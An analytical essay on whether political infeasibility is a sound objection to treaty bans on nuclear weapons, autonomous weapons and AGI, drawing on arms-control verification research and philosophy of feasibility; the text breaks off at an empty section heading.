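# Political feasibility as an objection to bans on AGI, autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons

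## The objection and the three bans it is used against

States have used treaties to ban particular weapons since the nineteenth century. Campaigners and many governments now want bans on nuclear weapons and on weapons that choose their own targets. Some also want a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Critics object that all three bans are politically infeasible because the governments whose consent would make them work will never give it.

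On 27 March 2017 delegates from more than 100 countries met at United Nations headquarters in New York to begin negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons. The United States boycotted the talks. Mizukawa's *First round of U.N. talks on nuclear ban treaty, Part 1* (2017) recounts that the US ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, was holding a news conference as they opened. In remarks carried by the news agency AFP (2017), she said she wanted nothing more for her family than a world without nuclear weapons, "but we have to be realistic". She asked whether anyone believed "that North Korea would agree to a ban on nuclear weapons". The Indian news site Rediff (2017) reported that she did not want those "trying to keep the peace" to go without the weapons. The talks went ahead, and 122 states backed the finished text on 7 July.

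Haley's remarks contain both parts of the feasibility objection. The first is that the governments that matter will never agree to measures strict enough to remove the danger. The second is that the measures they will agree to are too weak to remove it. According to the objection, no ban is therefore worth pursuing.

A strict measure, in this sense, is a binding limit on important capabilities, with checks on whether states comply and consequences for those that do not. Weak measures include declarations, codes of conduct, and treaties that require little of their members or that nobody can check. A measure's political feasibility is how likely the relevant governments are to adopt and keep it if its supporters seriously try to bring it about. Haley, with some 20 allied ambassadors beside her, named North Korea as the obstacle, but her own government was leading the boycott, so she was partly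 describing a choice that Washington had made.

### What each ban would forbid

Those talks produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). It forbids its members to develop, test, make, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, according to *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a guide from the research group Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The treaty has been in force since January 2021. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reported that 101 countries had joined or begun to join by December 2026. None of the nine nuclear-armed states was among them, nor were the NATO members, Japan, South Korea or Australia, which all rely on American nuclear protection. The older Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges its five nuclear-armed members to pursue disarmament but sets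 no date. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

Haley's argument still has defenders. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues that it is "simply unrealistic" to expect Russia or China to accept "any meaningful limitations" on their build-ups. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) repeats the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when states need it least. He supports the other half of the objection with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American officials expected the treaty to dissuade the Soviet Union from building large offensive forces, but by his account the largest Soviet build-up of such forces came after Moscow signed.

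An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A ban on building or using such weapons would still allow much military AI. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Stuart Russell excludes remotely piloted drones, because a person flies them, and antimissile systems, because their targets are missiles, not people. Advocates and opponents who met in Boston in late 2019 considered a narrower ban that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. This would prohibit small drones built to kill individuals but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft.

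No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though the general laws of war, such as the rule against attacking civilians, apply to them. States discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN forum that decides by consensus. In November 2026, the CCW's members gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

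In July 2015 Russell helped to launch an open letter calling for a ban, which 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed. Within days Evan Ackerman replied in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that no letter, declaration or ratified ban would keep people from building armed autonomous robots, because the barriers to building them were too low. Unlike Haley's doubt that the crucial government would sign, Ackerman's objection would hold even if every government signed.

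The diplomats Russell met in Geneva seem to have been closer to Haley's view. The Americans and the British reacted badly to his case for a ban, and he suspected that they wanted to stay ahead of any enemy who would develop such weapons. Nuclear planners reasoned in much the same way during the Cold War. They thought giving up a weapon that a rival kept was worse than both sides keeping it.

A ban on AGI would forbid developing AI beyond some level of ability. Most current proposals set the limit higher, at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. No treaty restricts the development of either. Existing AI laws govern how companies test, document and sell their models, but none limits how capable a model may be.

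The AGI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt made the feasibility objection to a ban on AGI in 2012. They judged AGI "very unlikely to be explicitly banned" at any stage. They argued that before a dramatic breakthrough, early versions would be too useful to give up, and officials would have no clear test to distinguish them from ordinary software. After a breakthrough, they argued, AGI's value would be too obvious, and countries that held back would fall behind. They added that a failed ban could be riskier than no ban, since it would push the work out of cooperative countries and into "rogue nations". They also thought AGI would be harder to police than nuclear weapons, because nuclear programmes and tests leave physical traces that other countries can detect from a distance.

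### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Negotiators first agree on a treaty's text and adopt it by vote or consensus, which does not bind any state. A government that then signs the treaty declares that it intends to join. From that point, general treaty law requires it to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but the treaty's own duties do not apply until it ratifies. Ratification is a state's formal consent, given after any approval its constitution requires, which in many countries is a vote in the legislature. A state can also accede without signing first, which has the same legal effect as ratifying.

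Ratification has no effect until the treaty enters into force, and each treaty sets its own condition for that. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) needed 50 ratifications, reached that number in October 2020 and took effect 90 days later.

The totals that campaigners publish can combine these stages. The Simons Foundation's *100 states have now signed, ratified, or acceded to the Treaty*, a notice published after Tonga acceded to the TPNW, counts 75 full parties and 25 states that had signed but not ratified, and so had not yet taken on the treaty's duties.

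A treaty does not bind states that stay out, and members may leave. A party to the TPNW must give 12 months' notice and cannot withdraw while it is involved in an armed conflict, according to *About the treaty to prohibit nuclear weapons*, a guide by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. During Donald Trump's first term, the United States left both the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, and the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. Trachtenberg attributes both withdrawals to Russian violations.

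### Keeping a treaty and reducing a danger

Compliance means that states do what an agreement says. Effectiveness is how far a measure reduces the danger compared with what would have happened without it. Tonga complies with the TPNW by having no nuclear weapons, but its accession didn't reduce the world's arsenals, because Tonga was never going to build a warhead. A treaty can also be effective without full compliance. If a state promises to scrap 1,000 warheads and secretly keeps 50, it has violated the agreement, but the world still has 950 fewer warheads. Whether states comply with a treaty is therefore weak evidence of whether it works.

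The second half of the feasibility objection is about effectiveness, and some of the TPNW's sympathisers openly admit the treaty's shortcomings there. The treaty's first review conference was held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the conference by the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours disarmament, concedes that the treaty "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states" to disarm. It lists soaring spending on nuclear weapons and threats to resume testing among the developments of the past five years. Those trends do not prove the treaty ineffective, because things might have been worse without it. The association credits it with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing, but nobody has a good way to measure that. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke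 Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the closing declaration attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", but the declaration places no obligation on the nine governments that have nuclear weapons.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Any nuclear-armed state that joined the TPNW, for instance, would have to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to verify that it was not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* notes that the treaty leaves members to designate later the authority that would confirm the state had irreversibly disarmed.

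Inspections may also give little warning of breakout, in which a country that has been complying quickly acquires the banned capability before others can respond. For example, a country with a lawful uranium enrichment plant might expel its inspectors and start enriching uranium for a bomb.

Breakout is easiest where the technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, or both safe and dangerous ones. Software that lets a driverless car track pedestrians could also help a weapon find people. As Russell points out in his essay in Issues in Science and Technology, every component of an autonomous weapon already existed by 2015, many of them in civilian products. A government that bans the weapon but keeps those products has most of what it would need to build the weapon later, and an inspector would find nothing illegal about them.

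### Two objections that are easily mistaken for it

Some opponents think a ban would be a bad idea even if every government could be trusted to keep it. At the Geneva talks, the American and British delegations have generally argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the risk to civilians because automated targeting is faster and more accurate. Russell replies that this assumes armies will use the new weapons much as they now use piloted drones. If more parties use them, more often and against other kinds of target, civilian deaths could rise even if targeting is more accurate. According to Jurist, Russia has maintained that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous technology, which would make a new treaty unnecessary. Opponents of the TPNW argue, according to NTI, that the treaty is divisive and could undermine the NPT.

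One way to tell this objection from the feasibility objection is to ask whether the speaker would want the ban if every state signed and complied with it. Haley would, if we take her at her word. A delegate who believes that autonomous weapons save civilian lives would still not want a ban on them, and better verification should not change that delegate's mind.

Other opponents deny that there is anything to ban. In November 2017, Russell showed the Geneva delegates a short film about swarms of tiny killer drones. The Russian ambassador angrily asked, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Earlier that year, a Turkish manufacturer had unveiled the Kargu, an armed drone about the size of a dinner plate. A 2021 UN report described Kargus autonomously hunting retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. In the AGI debate, opponents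 of a ban similarly claim that AGI is far off or would be harmless.

Evidence about the technology can rebut the ambassador's argument but does little against the feasibility objection, because a government may accept that a weapon is real and terrible and still expect its rivals to build it. Speakers often conflate the arguments, and governments have a motive to do so because blaming a rival's likely refusal is less awkward than admitting they want the weapon. If a government is asked whether it would want a ban that everyone kept, its answer shows what it is prepared to say in public, which may differ from what it would do if the rival agreed.

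## What it means to call a ban politically infeasible

The feasibility objection runs in four steps:

1. Every measure strong enough to reduce the danger much is politically infeasible.
2. Every politically feasible measure is too weak to reduce the danger much.
3. A measure is worth pursuing only if it is both feasible and effective.
4. Therefore no measure, and so no ban, is worth pursuing.

Steps 1 and 2 are logically the same claim, although they seem to be separate findings about governments and treaties. "If a measure is effective, it is infeasible" is the contrapositive of "if a measure is feasible, it is ineffective", and both mean that no measure is both feasible and effective.

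A single measure that is both effective and politically feasible would refute the claim that none exists. Examples that support the claim prove much less. Trachtenberg's case, the 1972 treaty on missile defences, is at most one feasible measure that failed, and another might succeed. To prove the claim, a critic would have to show that governments would refuse every effective measure, or that every measure they might accept would fail. A critic can never check every measure, because negotiators keep thinking of new ones, as the Boston group did in 2019 when it considered banning only small autonomous weapons. An effective treaty on some other weapon refutes the claim about dangerous technologies in general, but a critic may still have reasons specific to AGI for thinking that no AGI ban could be both effective and feasible.

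"Feasible" and "effective" are matters of degree, so anyone who uses them as yes-or-no terms has chosen cut-offs, usually without stating them. Suppose a measure counts as effective only if it removes the whole danger, and as feasible only if governments would probably adopt it within a few years. Very likely no measure meets both definitions. But step 3 then looks wrong, because a measure with a one-in-three chance of halving the danger would meet neither and could still be well worth pursuing.

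Many critics probably mean the milder claim that the stronger a measure is, the less likely governments are to adopt it. This is plausible, since stronger measures require governments to give up more. But some measure could still be both reasonably strong and reasonably likely to be adopted. Suppose the chance of adoption falls steadily from 90% for a measure that removes 10% of the danger to 10% for one that removes 90%. A measure in the middle would then have a 50% chance of removing half the danger. The objection succeeds only if the chance of adoption collapses before measures become strong enough to matter. Whether it does is a factual question, and the answer may differ between nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and AGI.

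### "They will not" and "they cannot"

Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, complained that people used the phrase far less precisely than they spoke of economic or technical feasibility. He defined a proposal as feasible if it satisfies all the relevant constraints, so anyone who calls a proposal infeasible should be able to name the constraint it breaks. He sorted political constraints into shortages of political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute costs and benefits, and the rules of existing institutions.

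The CCW's consensus rule is an institutional constraint, because it lets a single government block a text on autonomous weapons. No such rule stops a government that could ratify a ban but does not want to. Under Majone's approach, the critic would have to explain that government's refusal, perhaps by saying that most of the burden would fall on whichever country is ahead. That explanation is more useful to negotiators than the word "infeasible", because they can sometimes change who bears the burden.

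Philosophers came to the question later, mostly because they wanted to know whether people can have a duty to do something infeasible. *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood 2007) defines feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". This separates feasibility from both bare possibility and likelihood. No law of nature stops a person without medical training from performing successful brain surgery, but it isn't feasible because they would almost certainly fail if they tried. A father who is so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of going to his daughter's hockey game would get there if he tried, so going is feasible for him even though it is unlikely. By this definition, a ban is feasible for a government that could adopt it but doesn't want to.

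Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), split the idea into two tests, one binary and one graded. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, put both into symbols. An outcome O is feasible in the binary sense if some person or organised group has an available action A that gives it any chance at all:

BF(O) if and only if there is an A such that P(O | A) > 0

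Only hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, can make an outcome fail this test. The graded test measures how probable the outcome is if the agent takes the best action available:

SF(O) = P(O | max A)

Soft constraints lower this number. They include economic conditions, institutions, culture and the motives of other people, all of which can change.

Bans on nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and AGI would break no law of nature, so all three pass the binary test. Lawford-Smith admits that this test is too easy to pass to settle much in politics. She accepts that a goal with zero feasibility is never worth pursuing, but argues that one with low feasibility sometimes is, because success would be so good. The feasibility objection most often goes wrong when critics present evidence that a ban is very unlikely, which is a low score on the graded test, and then draw a conclusion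 that only a score of zero would justify.

Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, gives a government's reluctance more weight. Economists call the boundary around everything an economy can make with its labour, materials and know-how a "production possibility frontier". Wiens extends the idea to politics by counting institutional capacity and motivation among the inputs. A goal is feasible only if people have, or could come to have, enough of every resource it requires at the same time. He imagines a goal that requires 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. A country might be able to raise any one of these but not all of them together, because resources used to raise one are not available for the others.

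On this account, a ban that governments could adopt but do not want may be infeasible, but only if nothing people could do with their present resources would ever produce enough political will. A lack of will today does not make the ban infeasible, since people can build up will as they can build up money. Wiens doubts that anyone can locate the frontier of what is feasible with confidence, especially beyond the medium term, and a critic who borrows his account has to accept that doubt too.

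Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, also stresses that actions that are each feasible alone can be infeasible together. The United States could give up its nuclear weapons, or it could keep promising its allies nuclear protection, but it could not do both. An American official who calls disarmament infeasible may mean that it is infeasible while the United States keeps its promises to Japan. That conflict is real, but it doesn't settle whether disarmament or the promises should give way.

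Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, proposes that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. He grants that people have no duty to do what they cannot do, but denies that being unwilling to do something also removes the duty. For example, a man who cannot stand to sit in a business meeting with a woman still has a duty not to discriminate. Wiens challenged the argument, and Estlund (2015) defended it in *Reply to Wiens*. If Estlund is right and governments ought to give up nuclear weapons, they still have that duty even if they are certain to refuse.

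Estlund's argument is of limited help to campaigners. He says that an institutional proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave, and in *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020) he explains that he is defending standards of justice, not practical proposals. A treaty is a practical proposal, so his defense does not cover it. Campaigners can answer Haley by saying that the nuclear powers could disarm if they chose to. This identifies who is to blame, but it does not show that campaigning for a ban is a sensible use of the next ten years.

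### Whose choices count, and by when

Lawford-Smith argues that a feasibility claim makes little sense until we know whose project it is about. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, since he only has to lift the restrictions. It is not very feasible for Australia to accept them as immigrants, because Australia cannot make him lift those restrictions. Other people's reluctance counts as a constraint on what an agent can do, but the agent's own reluctance does not. She adds that it would be foolish to rely on someone we cannot influence, even if he could easily act.

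Haley's remarks were therefore partly right and partly wrong. Kim's likely refusal constrained anything Washington might attempt. The American refusal constrained the diplomats negotiating the ban, but it did not constrain Washington. The definition of political feasibility takes the point of view of a ban's supporters. It assumes that they will work for the ban and treats governments' reluctance as an obstacle.

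Choosing the agent gets harder inside a government. An American president who wants to ratify a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Hostile senators are a constraint if the agent is the president, but if the agent is the United States as a whole, they are part of it and their hostility is only unwillingness. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) makes a related point against Wiens. A small group of American volunteers may have to drop health reform to campaign for electoral reform, but a senator who wants to help a health bill pass only has to vote for it. A disarmament charity and a president differ in the same way, so an estimate of the world's total political will is little help in judging what either can do.

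The problem is worse with several governments, because they may not form an agent at all. Lawford-Smith contrasts a fruit-pickers' union, which can decide to bring in a vineyard's grapes, with a crowd that has no means of deciding anything together. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, shows why the difference matters with an example in which everyone on Earth who can touch their own nose tries to do so next Tuesday. Nearly all would succeed, so if feasibility means how likely people are to succeed if they try, this worldwide act is more feasible than a football team's plan to score a goal. That is absurd, because nobody could get everyone to try. The same objection applies to the claim that nuclear disarmament is feasible because the nine nuclear-armed governments could manage it if they all tried.

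Stemplowska also offers a test for telling unwillingness from inability. An agent is merely unwilling if some conceivable incentive would move it to act. Governments respond to incentives, so by this test most refusals to join a ban are unwillingness. But she includes incentives that nobody could offer, such as immortality. A government that would disarm in return for perfect safety from all its enemies therefore counts as able to disarm, even though negotiators can't offer that safety.

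A feasibility claim should also specify a date. Lawford-Smith notes that she cannot speak Portuguese but can learn it by taking a class. People could once have asked whether abolishing slavery was feasible, and we now know that it was. Wiens quotes Goodluck Jonathan, then Nigeria's president, as saying in 2012 that it was not feasible to launch a continental free trade area in Africa by 2017. African governments signed the agreement in March 2018. Jonathan was right about the date, but anyone who took him to mean that a free trade area would never be feasible would have been wrong.

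Early choices can also affect which later ones are feasible. In *Political Feasibility*, a short essay for E-International Relations, Hamlin says that a world free of nuclear weapons is technically feasible but that existing political institutions make it politically infeasible. He treats this as a fact about the present system, so such a world could become feasible if the system changed. But what a system can change into depends on where it starts, and a reform that makes one outcome possible may make others impossible.

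### A small chance of a large effect

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows why a low chance of adoption does not settle whether a ban is worth pursuing. Suppose that a strict measure has a 2% chance of adoption and would remove 90% of a risk. A weak measure has a 60% chance and would remove 1%. Multiplying each chance by the effect gives the expected reduction:

- strict measure: 0.02 × 90% = 1.8%
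- weak measure: 0.60 × 1% = 0.6%

The strict measure has three times the expected benefit, even though it will almost certainly not be adopted. Someone who considered only the chance of adoption would choose the wrong measure.

The ranking is sensitive to small changes in the estimates, though. The strict measure ranks higher only if its chance of adoption is above about 0.67%, or one in 150, and few people could credibly say whether the chance of a worldwide ban on superintelligence is 2% or half of 1%. A modest change in the weak measure's effect matters as much, since the two would tie if the weak measure removed 3% of the risk.

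Some of the 2% chance may also exist without the campaign. If the strict measure had a 1.5% chance anyway, perhaps because a disaster might frighten governments into it, then campaigning adds only half a percentage point. The campaign's expected contribution is then 0.45%, less than the weak measure's 0.6% if that measure would have had no chance without a campaign of its own. Money and diplomats' time also have other uses, and one of them may be better than both measures. A middling treaty with a 20% chance of removing 15% of the risk has an expected value of 3%. Advocates of strict bans and their critics both tend to overlook such options because they argue as if the strict and weak measures were the only choices.

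A failed attempt can also do harm. Lawford-Smith warns that weighing feasibility against desirability without considering risk is a rule of thumb that sometimes gives wrong answers. If the attempt makes the original risk 2% worse in the 98% of cases where the strict measure fails, the expected harm is 1.96%, which outweighs the 1.8% gain.

Goertzel and Pitt's fear that AGI work would move to "rogue nations" is of this kind. But most failures would not have that effect. If no country adopts the ban, careful developers keep working. The harm arises when careful countries adopt a ban and reckless ones do not. If the chance of that is 10%, the partial ban would have to make the risk 18% worse to cancel the expected gain. It might well do so, and the increase could be even larger if the careful developers were the main check on the others.

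Estlund discusses a puzzle with the same structure, which he takes from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate has a duty to accept a book review and write it, but if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to accept and write the review, and also that he ought not to accept it. Similarly, it may be that governments ought to adopt a ban and keep it, but should not adopt one that only the careful among them will keep. Ban advocates can reduce the danger of a partial ban by writing a treaty that takes effect only once the important states have joined, but this lets any one of those states block the treaty.

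### When expecting failure helps to cause it

Judging a ban infeasible can make it less likely to happen. Southwood observes in *The feasibility issue* that people use such judgements to decide which options to discuss. Once officials judge an option infeasible, they stop asking whether it would be a good idea, and presumably nobody drafts a treaty or designs the inspections. Governments may then have no treaty ready to sign if a crisis later makes them willing.

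Southwood thinks these judgements are often mistaken, and the mistakes he describes are easy to find in arguments about bans. People call something infeasible when they mean that it is unlikely or that they think it is wrong. They also confuse one proposal with another. His example is a person who calls a carbon-neutral economy infeasible when it is infeasible only without higher petrol prices. Someone who dismisses every limit on autonomous weapons because the major powers will never give up autonomous submarines makes the same mistake.

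Governments that would like to join a ban may also stay out because they expect others to. Wiens points out that decent, well-motivated people may refuse to cooperate when the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will do their part. He suggests that international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars for this reason. Suppose that each of ten governments would adopt a ban if it expected at least seven of the others to do so. All ten will adopt it if they all expect it to succeed, and none will if they all expect it to fail. The governments want the same things in both cases, and their forecast comes true either way. Formal models of treaty membership also include costs and penalties, but expectations alone can produce this result.

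Neither Southwood nor Wiens measures how often a ban fails for this reason, and campaigners have a motive to exaggerate the number. If three of those ten governments would stay out whatever the others did, each of the remaining seven could count on only six partners. The ban would fail however hopeful everyone was, and anyone who predicted its failure would be right. Haley has been right about North Korea so far, and it is hard to believe that Kim stayed out because an American ambassador doubted him. Ackerman's forecast about armed robots was based on how easy they are to build, which does not depend on anyone's confidence either.

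Ignoring an accurate forecast can also do harm. Southwood cites the failed Marxist experiments of the twentieth century as a warning of what can follow when people decide what ought to happen without credible assumptions about institutions and motives. A forecaster should at least be willing to say which governments will refuse, until when, and what would change their minds. A single failure does little to test such a forecast. Someone who gave the nuclear-armed states a 2% chance of joining a ban within ten years and someone who gave them 10% would both have expected them to stay out, as they did. Only a record of many attempts could show which forecast was more accurate.

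## Why strict agreements between rivals are hard to reach

In *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that states need arms control when they are hostile enough to fight, but that the same hostility keeps them from agreeing to limits that matter. States that trust each other could agree easily but have no need to. This argument offers a reason to forecast that rival governments will refuse a strict ban.

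Trachtenberg applies the paradox to the present. The United States neither wants nor needs arms control treaties with Britain or France. Many Americans would like one with Russia and China. But he thinks both governments are arming to displace the United States as the leading power, so a treaty that preserved the present balance would defeat their purpose.

Gray's paradox is close to the feasibility objection, but Gray considers easy agreements unnecessary because of who signs them, whereas the objection is that their terms are weak. Britain and France could accept a strict treaty with full inspections, but it would reduce no danger because neither threatens the other. A vague code of conduct between the United States and Russia would address a real danger but be too weak to reduce it. Gray therefore supports the objection's claim that strict agreements between rivals are hard to reach, but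 leaves open whether the agreements rivals can reach are too weak to help.

Gray's claim is also hard to test, because a defender can treat any successful treaty as proof that hostility had already eased. The United States and the Soviet Union were still adversaries in 1987 when they agreed, in the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, to scrap a whole class of missiles, but a defender can reply that relations had begun to improve by then.

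### What inspectors may see

Rivals have the most to save by agreeing to limit arms, so hostility alone does not explain why they fail to agree. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion. Two rivals could in principle agree to the same balance of arms that a race would have produced and save what the race would have cost. Coe and Vaynman's explanation for why rivals fail to agree is that the inspectors who verify an agreement may learn too much about the state they inspect. They find the usual explanation, that each rival fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove it is complying by letting inspectors in.

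In their model, state A worries that state B will arm. In each round A either acts against B, through war, sanctions or a build-up of its own, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to arm in secret. Arming costs B an amount k and succeeds in that round with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B has admitted inspectors. B will keep a promise not to arm only if

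δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two sides together save by avoiding a conflict or an arms race, which is also the most A can offer B for complying. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than after being caught and punished, and δ is the weight B gives to the next round. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

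To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1, and the next round counts as much as this one. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success in each round, A must be able to detect at least a third of attempts. If the chance is 20%, A must be able to detect at least 87.5% of them.

Inspections also have to be safe for B. An inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it, and the more access inspectors have, the more A could gain by exploiting what they learn. The deal can last only if what A could get by attacking plus what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly is no more than the total value available to the two of them.

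B's temptation to cheat thus sets a minimum level of detection, τ_min, and B's vulnerability sets a maximum, τ_max. If A's spies and satellites can reach τ_min, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. If they cannot, a deal is possible only when τ_min ≤ τ_max. Otherwise, any inspections good enough to deter B from cheating would also make B too easy to attack.

If inspections revealed nothing except whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible in this model, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect inspections, A would learn at once if B began arming and could respond no more slowly than it would have without a treaty, so the treaty would leave it no worse off. This assumes that A stays as ready to respond as it would have been without a treaty. Dodge complains that the United States instead lets its own weapons programmes lapse and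 obeys even the "spirit" of its agreements, while its adversaries ignore terms that become inconvenient.

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as an example. Saddam Hussein had suspended his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996. He could have proved it by opening every site, including his palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the programmes. But he lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him from assassination. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

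Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this problem Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. That seems too strong, because they also report that Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have prevented that.

The trade-off helps to explain which weapons governments agreed to limit between the world wars. The great powers capped their battleships in 1922 and 1930 without providing for inspections, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. They reached no such agreement on armies or air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were. Ministers feared that if France learned this, it would stop believing Britain's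 promise to defend it against Germany.

American and Soviet officials faced the same problem after 1945. The CIA noted in a 1951 report that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less chance to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. The arms races in the three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure does not show how much of the spending the trade-off between inspection and secrecy caused.

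Coe and Vaynman think several things could make inspections less of a threat to a state's security. An outside inspectorate could report only whether a state was complying, although states would have to trust it not to leak, and Iraq had good reason not to. Better satellites reduce the need for visits. Open societies already publish much of what inspectors might reveal. Negotiators can also accept limited access, as they did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but not of military bases. Critics attacked that gap, but Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might never have accepted a deal without it, and that imperfect inspections may still deter cheating.

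### Weapons that resemble civilian products

Dual-use technology makes inspection harder, but some kinds are much harder to inspect than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compare technologies by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely used.

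They applied this to 24 weapon technologies, some of which they split into periods because the technology changed, making 29 cases in all. The main pattern looks like this:

| | Few, specialised uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
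| **Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". Nuclear technology falls outside it because nuclear plants tend to stand apart from other industries and military bases, so inspecting them reveals little about anything else. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they mentioned no risk to the rest of their armed forces.

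Space technology moved into the dead zone during the 1970s, when spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and armed forces and businesses began using satellites widely. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might disclose enough to create "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

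The dead zone contains only five cases, and some are weak evidence. One is biological weapons since 1953, which states did ban, though without any means of verification. Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, but they record no attempt to limit them, so the lack of an agreement doesn't show that negotiations failed. They don't claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

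The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit the development of spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same facilities, but by the end of the decade it was putting its missiles in underground silos. Both changes happened over the same few years, so it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered more. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments can make a treaty easier to verify by building weapons that look different from civilian equipment.

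Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail for the same reasons that talks on anti-satellite weapons did. Inspectors could learn what a system was for only by examining its code, which might also expose other weapons or commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states restrict how they use AI instead of what they possess, but admit that other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Proposals to track computing power would give inspectors something physical to count. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so their findings provide little evidence about whether that could work.

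### Catching a violation in time

Detection protects other states only if it leaves them time to act. If a country could build a banned weapon in two months, and its rivals needed one month to notice and three to respond, they would be too late even if inspectors caught every violation. Battleships were easy to limit partly because a rival had years to notice a new one and start building its own.

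Coe and Vaynman note that a total ban on nuclear weapons needs more monitoring than a limit of 100. Ten hidden warheads would change little between two countries with 100 each, but could decide a war if neither country was supposed to have any. Abolition therefore requires the most intrusive inspections, which governments are least willing to accept. This supports the first half of the feasibility objection to abolition, but it is a weaker argument against a low limit, which might remove much of the danger and be easier to verify.

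Treaty designers can also slow breakout instead of speeding up detection. A country with an enrichment plant and a stock of enriched uranium may be weeks from a bomb, while a country with neither must build the plant first. But slowing breakout this way means giving up useful civilian equipment, which burdens the economy as well as the armed forces.

### A rival's gains and opponents at home

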